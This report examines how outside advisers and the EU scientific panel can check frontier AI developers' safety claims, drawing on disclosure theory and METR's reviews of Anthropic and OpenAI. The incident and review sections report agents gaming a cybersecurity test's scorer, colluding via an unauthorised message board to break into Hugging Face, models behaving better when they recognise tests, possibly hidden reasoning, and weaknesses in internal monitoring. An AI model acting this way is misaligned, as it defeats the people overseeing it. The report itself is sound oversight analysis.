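| Developer's claim | Evidence open to outsiders | Can outsiders check it? |
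|---|---|---|
| "Our policy commits us to outside testing" | The text of the policy | Yes |
| "Our product refuses requests of this kind" | Trials on the product | Yes, for the version and prompts they try |
| "Our open-weight model stays harmless after fine-tuning" | The weights | Largely, with enough skill and computing power |
| "The model scored 80 per cent on a public benchmark" | A new run of the benchmark | Partly, since settings may differ and the model may have trained on the questions |
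| "We followed our safety policy before release" | Dates, published reports, staff testimony | Partly: a missing report may be visible, but a superficial review looks like a thorough one |
| "No test before release revealed a serious danger" | None, unless somebody discloses a result | No |
| "We monitor the AI agents we use internally" | None, short of an incident | No |
| "We have no unreleased model that is more dangerous" | None, unless somebody discloses one | No |

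Outsiders without access are best able to check claims about written commitments and products already on sale. But a government deciding whether to intervene before a release, or worried about what a company does with a model it never releases, needs to know whether the claims at the bottom of the table are true.

### Advice that needs no secrets

Advisers do much useful work without checking developers' claims. A legislature drafting a reporting law wants to know what developers should have to disclose, to whom and how often. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, independent experts advise governments on the categories and content of developers' reports. An expert needs no confidential files to recommend that developers report near misses, as airlines do, or that they undergo a yearly independent audit. Charnock and colleagues note that the Illinois law SB 315 requires such an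 audit of large frontier developers. The finding that none of 12 developers promised not to interfere with outside reports came entirely from published text, and it suggests an obvious rule against such interference.

Some advice on rules benefits from access. An expert advising on the test score at which a developer should stop a release would want to know how current models score and how reliable the test is. Kolt and colleagues argue that policymakers cannot set suitable objectives without seeing how companies build and use the technology. They note that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. So experts can design a reporting duty from public knowledge, but they may need to see some of the reports to set its thresholds well.

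### What silence tells a sceptical audience

An adviser who cannot see withheld evidence might still learn something from the developer's decision to withhold it. Developers have an obvious motive to be selective. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts some reluctance to publish stress tests that point to weak safeguards. If everyone knows about this motive, a sceptical audience can allow for it.

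In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, his best policy is to state the exact number.

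This is called unraveling. Among AI developers, the company with the best test results would publish them first, to stand out. The audience would then think less of the companies that stayed silent, so the next best would publish too, and so on until only the company with the worst results had nothing to gain by publishing. If this worked, governments could do without confidential access for many purposes, because scepticism alone would force companies to publish the evidence.

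Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom states that, for the result to hold, the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when something is missing. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A minister with an hour to read a long system card is in much the same position as this buyer.

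Unraveling can fail when the audience does not know what evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. As Jiang (2019) summarises the model in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, the informed party may have no evidence, and a party with bad evidence can pretend to have none. The audience therefore cannot treat silence as proof of bad news, so bad news can stay hidden.

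Jiang gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it seeks outside investors. The investors do not know when the private trading began, so the manager can leave out early losses and present a record that starts later. Even a long record does not rule out an earlier, worse period. A developer could likewise describe its early, alarming safety test runs as preliminary and report only the series that followed.

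Silence may also have an innocent explanation. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists the cost of disclosure among the standard reasons why unraveling fails, and AI developers face such costs. Suppose a company publishes its cybersecurity results and nothing on biological weapons. It may not have run the biological tests, it may have run them and got bad results, or it may have got good results that it could not explain without revealing dangerous details. An adviser without access cannot tell which of these happened, and the company knows this.

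The assumption that nobody lies is also less secure for AI than for apples. A buyer can open the box and count the apples, but an outsider cannot check a reported test result against the original record. The report's truthfulness therefore depends on the developer's honesty and any legal penalty for false statements.

### An illustration with ten tests

Invented numbers can show how much selective disclosure matters. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Each available test flags a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 5 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent of one another. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous, given what she has seen, is

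(0.2 × D) ÷ (0.2 × D + 0.8 × S)

where D is the chance of her seeing this if the model is dangerous, and S is the chance if it is safe.

| What the adviser sees | D | S | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean result, from a test the developer named in advance | 0.70 | 0.95 | About 16% |
| One clean result, which the developer picked from ten | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | About 20% |
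| All ten results, all clean | 0.028 | 0.599 | About 1% |
| All ten results, one flagged | 0.121 | 0.315 | About 9% |
| All ten results, two flagged | 0.233 | 0.075 | About 44% |

If a developer runs ten tests and reports only one clean result, that result is almost no evidence of safety, because almost any model, however dangerous, will pass at least one of the ten. The same result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to 16 per cent if the developer committed to that test beforehand. Complete disclosure can be reassuring even when it includes bad news. An adviser who sees all ten results, with one flagged, will be less worried than if she had seen a single clean result, though she would still want to look into the flag.

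Suppose that two of the ten tests flagged the model and the developer publishes only the eight clean results. An adviser who believes these are the only results will put the probability of danger at about 2 per cent. If she knows that the developer ran ten tests and was free to publish all the results, she can reason like Grossman's buyer and infer that the other two flagged the model, which raises her estimate to 44 per cent. A complete list of the tests, without results, would be enough to correct her and would be much less sensitive than the results. She could infer less from the list if the developer had a credible security reason for withholding two results.

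Dye's problem arises even with a single test. If the adviser knows that the developer ran it and has published nothing, she can infer that it flagged the model, and the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 20 to 60 per cent. If there is only an even chance that the developer ran the test, silence raises the probability to about 24 per cent. A developer with a bad result therefore stays silent, because it would rather she believe the lower figure.

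The example also shows what checking a number involves. A single test would expose a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time, while ten tests would produce at least one flag about 97 per cent of the time. Ten tests would also flag a safe model at least once about 40 per cent of the time, so the adviser has to count the flags, not just check whether there were any. The ten-test figures assume that the tests are independent. If the tests shared a weakness so completely that one result always predicted the other nine, ten clean results would be no more informative than one, and the probability would stay at 16 per cent.

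### Why access may not be enough

Some people who accept all of this doubt that access would solve the problem. An adviser inside a company may also see only what the company selects for her, in which case the calculation for a hand-picked clean result still applies. According to Charnock and colleagues, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved and had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts than they first received.

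Investigators on site can ask for information and see whether they get it, which is one advantage they have over readers of a system card. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they give the evaluator that reason. An evaluator who is refused then knows that the record exists and that the company chose not to show it. This brings her closer to the buyer in Milgrom's model, who can tell when something is missing.

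The investigators at OpenAI also had only six days on site, and so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. They expect audits at the two lower grades, which rely more heavily on information from the company, to catch some honest mistakes but to be less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two higher grades, which aim to detect deception, were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026, so for now a company that passes an audit may still have deceived the auditor.

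Tests may fail to reveal that a model is dangerous. The experiment with o3 suggested that a model may behave better when its reasoning mentions that it is being tested. In the illustration, suppose that a dangerous model recognised every test and behaved well enough to be flagged only as often as a safe one. Ten clean results would then leave the probability of danger at 20 per cent, even if the adviser had watched every test in full. Access to the model's internals might help her, if the tools for reading them are accurate enough.

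These objections show that access is not enough to check every claim. That is compatible with the three-step argument, which holds only that some claims cannot be checked without access. The objections do count against access that is expensive or risky to grant and too shallow to expose a false claim. Shallow access could even do harm if it led people to mistake an endorsement for a check. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. An expert who has spent a week at a developer's offices will probably sound more authoritative than one who has only read the website, whether or not she was in a position to find anything. To judge whether she was, a minister can ask her which records she requested, which she received, and what she would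 have expected to see in them if the company's claim were false.

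## What reviewers found when shown unpublished evidence

In a few published reviews, outside advisers say what records they requested from a developer, what they received and whether it changed their opinion. METR wrote or co-wrote all the reviews below, the first in October 2025 and the latest in November 2026.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report on two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the models might act on their own initiative in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or hiding flaws in code. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They relied on three claims about Opus 4: it was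 unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR began its review on 20 August. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of data from its tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that training had not penalised it for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which would put many people in a position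 to notice a false one.

In one of these answers, Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because a model penalised in training for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that the model has no such intention. METR listed this as a significant problem with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. It still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because it thought the model was not capable enough for the problem to create much risk. Anthropic also published information about the training pressure in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

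METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff in private. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability.

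Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions publicly. METR compared the redacted and unredacted texts and found that the cuts were small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered subjects such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR judged that publishing this material would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done some harm. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were the estimates of effective compute and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR used these details to decide that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, so readers of the public version have to rely on METR's judgment on that point.

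A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. An earlier draft listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's criticisms before publication.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next review covered Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the five passages redacted from the public version, shared another internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the report on 11 February and returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both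 versions and a list of the dropped criticisms. It recommends its review of the version Anthropic first submitted (METR, 2026).

The five redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions had more influence, sometimes in Anthropic's favour. The company had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that people had checked these and found them no more worrying than the rest. After receiving this and other details of the scans, METR downgraded a significant criticism to a minor one. It withdrew another criticism after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research.

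Other answers weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably as well behaved as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, because the two were similar in training and ability. But the details it privately gave METR about changes in scale and training, together with METR's own tests, suggested that the models might differ too much for Opus 4.5's record to give strong assurance. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered errors. Much of this correspondence does not appear in the risk report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR's favourable verdict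 on the five redactions therefore covers only part of what the public cannot see.

METR found one overstatement in material that anyone could have read. Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. In the final results, none of the 16 staff surveyed thought the model could be made to do so within three months. According to the published system card, three of them had first called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it was very unsure how much. The final result was weak evidence in any case, because even if the 16 were a random sample, zero out of 16 is compatible with about one in six of all staff holding the opposite opinion.

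METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It marked one of Anthropic's four main claims "Uncertain", the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of some milder misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, it had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because of publicly available evidence that people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

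Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, although METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about how training had changed. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

### Automated research, May 2026

In May, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered the risk that a model could contribute to a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic again supplied unpublished material, and METR could also use some of what it had learned in its previous review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

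Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research. AI could greatly speed up AI research, and add to the danger, while people still did part of the work.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research required in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. An outsider could have made the second observation without any access. Anthropic's unpublished material helped METR judge the company's argument, but METR needed other evidence to decide whether the conclusion was true. A government that asked only whether the reviewers agreed with the company would not have learned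 that their agreement depended on this other evidence.

METR also reviewed the changes that Anthropic planned to make in response. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion.

### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed how four companies were using AI agents internally, whether or not they had released the models involved. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The process, as METR describes it, had these steps:

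1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about what they could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the four companies together. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, puts its length at more than 300 pages.
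5. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to detect and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months as the models improved. Part of the evidence on opportunity came from a separate exercise at Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks testing internal monitoring there and found previously unknown weaknesses. In October METR published a similar result from OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research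 employee had also spent three weeks.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but METR disclosed that they kept other forms of control. Until a company had approved the use of its unpublished information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling anyone. According to METR's account of the process, a company could have read the private report about itself before deciding whether to leave. Four companies finished, but the public cannot tell whether another withdrew because it disliked what METR had found.

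Companies could also redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. The companies removed some details that supported the report's main claims but did not meet this standard. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It linked this, the silent exit and its restraint about unflattering claims to its need for good working relationships with the companies. One reader of the summary commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

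The finding about small rogue deployments was uncomfortable for the companies, which suggests that the conditions did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. The report's omissions call for more caution. For instance, if a particular criticism doesn't name a company, that is not good evidence that the criticism doesn't apply to it.

### The Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders study the incident. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

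The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours they developed a universal way to cheat, and then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had put in separate sandboxes, used an unauthorised shared message board. According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in the attack. At least one refused, after identifying another agent's uploads as malicious in its reasoning. Hugging Face's own records could have shown the intrusion, but investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to learn what the agents were trying to achieve.

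Wijk and colleagues say their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but they concentrated on the last seven days, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. By concentrating on the attack itself, the reviewers could learn a good deal about the agents' aims but less about how the agents came to have them.

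The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It should also examine whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with the causes. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, and accepted that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

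The investigators had to ask OpenAI for fuller transcripts. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mention in the report, but they could not judge the importance of records it never showed them. A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, with a law requiring it after serious incidents if necessary.

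OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes it as an account of how the agents hacked Hugging Face, whereas the outside investigators wrote about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The two reports therefore complement each other more than they check each other. Both reports also drew on transcripts held by OpenAI, which set the main period under study. If OpenAI had missed an important group of agents or defined the incident too narrowly, the outside report could have repeated the error.

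Anthropic made an error of that kind in its own search for incidents. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the scan had missed, and found a fourth case in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found the missing set because it had to prepare a complete collection for METR, which had not yet examined the material.

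The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not yet know of it in March, when METR counted weeks of public use without a major incident in the model's favour. METR's statement was still accurate, because the incident happened during a test before the public release. But a lack of known incidents is less reassuring when the search for them was incomplete, as Anthropic's first search was.

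### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second full risk report in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for those tests to measure further progress. METR reviewed these two parts of the report separately, with very different levels of access.

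*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they expected future work to have different terms. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

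The reviewers saw only the internal report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning and read what it had withheld from the public, but they could not check its statements against the underlying records. Such a review would probably have missed the error about training pressure in 2025, because Anthropic discovered it only when METR asked for details. When the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, they were judging Anthropic's argument and had not verified its evidence.

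The review of the automated research section, published on 5 November, was part of a much deeper assessment. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October under one of the new arrangements for embedded evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that METR received a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

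METR had warned in May that Anthropic was neglecting acceleration short of full automation, and it later saw evidence that such acceleration was under way. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes and summarises METR's accompanying report, which estimates that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

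The unpublished evidence seems to have surprised METR's team, who, according to thezvi, had not expected substantial acceleration. He was less surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same, and an Anthropic system card six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But he notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had not accelerated, apart from a single jump. Results from unreleased models made that position much harder to defend. Without access to those results, an outsider could have reached METR's conclusion only by trusting the companies or someone else who had seen them.

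METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

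In 2025, METR could say that the redactions were minor and that few of them mattered. By November 2026, although it had seen much more evidence, it could make far less of the basis for its conclusions public. This may be hard to avoid, because the records that show how fast a company's research is moving are also the ones competitors would most want. Deeper access may therefore improve an adviser's judgement while making that judgement harder for others to check.

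### What access corrected, supported and left open

The clearest corrections from access were factual: the answer about training pressure, the number of incidents in Anthropic's tests, the performance the company had overstated in one experiment and, very probably, the survey response it had miscounted. Most came to light because someone asked for the details behind a summary or because Anthropic had to assemble its records for outsiders. None required white-box access to the model. Ministers who cannot get deep technical access for their advisers could still request the right to ask follow-up questions and see the original records.

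In other cases, access only gave reviewers better grounds for accepting what a developer had claimed. METR could confirm that the 2025 conclusion extended to Opus 4.1 and that the scans of Opus 4.6's training tasks were less worrying than they had first appeared. Such confirmation still has some value, because METR might have found the opposite. The October 2026 review offers less support because the reviewers had no underlying records to compare with the report.

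Most of the questions reviewers could not settle were about what a model might be concealing or how training had shaped it. METR could not tell whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from its testers, and the Hugging Face investigators had neither the time nor the scope to trace the agents' behaviour to its causes. In November METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, but did not say that they had. In that case, interpreting the evidence was a bigger difficulty than getting access to it, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

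METR did not reject Anthropic's estimate of the overall level of risk in any of its five reviews of the company's risk reports. The estimates may have been right, since the models caused no known catastrophe and METR's own tests supported some of the conclusions. But reviewers who cannot tell whether a model is hiding something might also have agreed with an estimate that was too low, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

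The record also comes largely from one organisation's dealings with one company. METR led all seven of these projects, and five of them concerned Anthropic alone. METR's reviewers used similar criteria across reports and built on what they had learned before, which makes the reviews easy to compare but could let a blind spot persist through all of them. Anthropic's internal critics examined some of the same evidence, but they work for the company. No second outside team has published a review of the same unredacted reports, so nobody yet knows how often other experts would have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

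## The EU scientific panel and its route to developers' documents

METR read Anthropic's and OpenAI's unpublished evidence because the companies agreed to show it. In the European Union, a panel of publicly appointed experts can obtain documents that a developer would rather not share, but only by persuading the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand them.

### The panel and its tasks

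The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, says the Commission must choose experts who are independent of any "provider", meaning a person or body that develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name. The experts advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They warn it of systemic risks, which come from the abilities of the most powerful models and could have large effects across the EU. They also help it develop tests and advise it on which models to classify as posing such risks. National authorities that police AI products can also ask the panel for help.

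The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) ("the panel regulation") caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, and reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that member states had pressed for national quotas. Zenner doubted that every small country had a suitable expert, and wanted people who had tested companies' advanced models from outside.

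The European Commission announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Zenner got at least part of what he wanted. Most members work in academia, but the Commission's list also includes Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, whose proposals for outside auditing appear earlier in this report, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who co-wrote the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Forty-nine of the 60 count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

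### A request for documents, step by step

Suppose the AI Office wants advice on how to measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks. One developer's system card gives a reassuring score but does not say how long each attempt lasted. A panel member suspects that the testers gave up too early, and wants the unpublished results. Under the panel regulation and Article 91 of the AI Act, she would have to go through these steps:

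1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints her as rapporteur, the member responsible for the task, with two other members as contributors.
2. She writes a request that names all three of them, states its purpose and shows that it is necessary and proportionate. She must show that a refusal would prevent her from doing the task, and that she is asking for no more material, and no finer detail, than the task requires.
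3. At least a third of the panel's members, 20 out of 60, authorise her to send the request.
4. The AI Office assesses the request, taking account of the need to protect trade secrets. It has two weeks from the day the request is complete. If it asks her for more information, the request does not count as complete until she supplies it. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
5. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission may send the developer a formal request with a deadline. The developer must answer, and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
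6. Before she sees the documents, she declares that she will use them only for the stated purpose and describes how she will keep them confidential. The AI Office can still refuse her access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.
7. The AI Office opens the documents to her and the two contributors through a secure system, for a limited time that it can extend if she justifies it.

The law allows the Commission to refuse at the fifth step. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it "may" issue a request when the panel has substantiated one. The panel regulation provides no appeal. However, the AI Office must report regularly on requests and decisions to the European AI Board, where the member states sit, so governments would learn of repeated refusals.

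Necessity may be the hardest thing to prove, because the rapporteur has to specify what she needs without knowing what exists. If she asks for the transcripts of every cyber test, the AI Office may reply that a summary table is enough. The table could give the length of each attempt but wouldn't show whether the model was close to succeeding when the testers stopped it. Read literally, the regulation's test is also strict, since a rapporteur can nearly always write some opinion without the documents. A more sensible reading is that an opinion with no real basis does not fulfil the task. No published decision yet shows which reading the AI Office will adopt.

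The panel's own rules determine how hard it is to collect 20 authorisations. The panel regulation lets the panel adopt a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. The threshold would be easy to meet if this procedure applies to document requests. Otherwise, the rapporteur needs 20 people with other jobs to read her draft and reply, which could delay her considerably.

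American developers are subject to these requests too, because the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It is less clear whether the panel can obtain documents about models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the panel has no claim to documents about such a model. The Commission could answer that the company is already a provider because of its other models, and that Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for whatever information the panel's tasks require.

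### What the readers must keep to themselves

Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality before starting work, and the panel regulation forbids members to divulge confidential information they acquire through the panel. The regulation also holds them to *Article 339* (2016) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article binds officials and committee members "even after their duties have ceased" and covers in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. A former member therefore cannot describe a developer's test results to her next employer.

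Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, one of which is revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. A rapporteur who discovered that a developer had lied could safely tell the AI Office, but would be unwise to rely on this exception to tell a newspaper, because neither Article 339 nor the panel regulation repeats it.

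The same article requires authorities to keep the data secure and to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Deletion protects the developer, but if somebody disputes the panel's advice a year later, the rapporteur may be unable to go back to the records. Separate Commission rules cover classified information, which usually requires a security clearance, and sensitive unclassified information.

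The panel regulation lets the Commission take "all appropriate measures" against a member who breaks these duties, but dismissal is the only measure it names. Dismissal is a weak deterrent for a member with a month left to serve. A developer might also be able to sue her under national trade-secret law, which would probably worry her more.

### Alerts, evaluations and the weights

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. A model can meet those conditions by having high-impact capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its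 training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). An alert needs a simple majority of the members, 31 out of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to close it or decide on measures such as demanding information or evaluating the model.

The panel can ask for documents to prepare an alert, but an alert does not itself give the panel any documents. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives preparing alerts as a purpose of the document route. If the panel requested documents for an alert, at most three members would have read them before the vote, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would come from members who had not. Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays only for work that the AI Office has requested, and only an appointed rapporteur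 can ask for documents.

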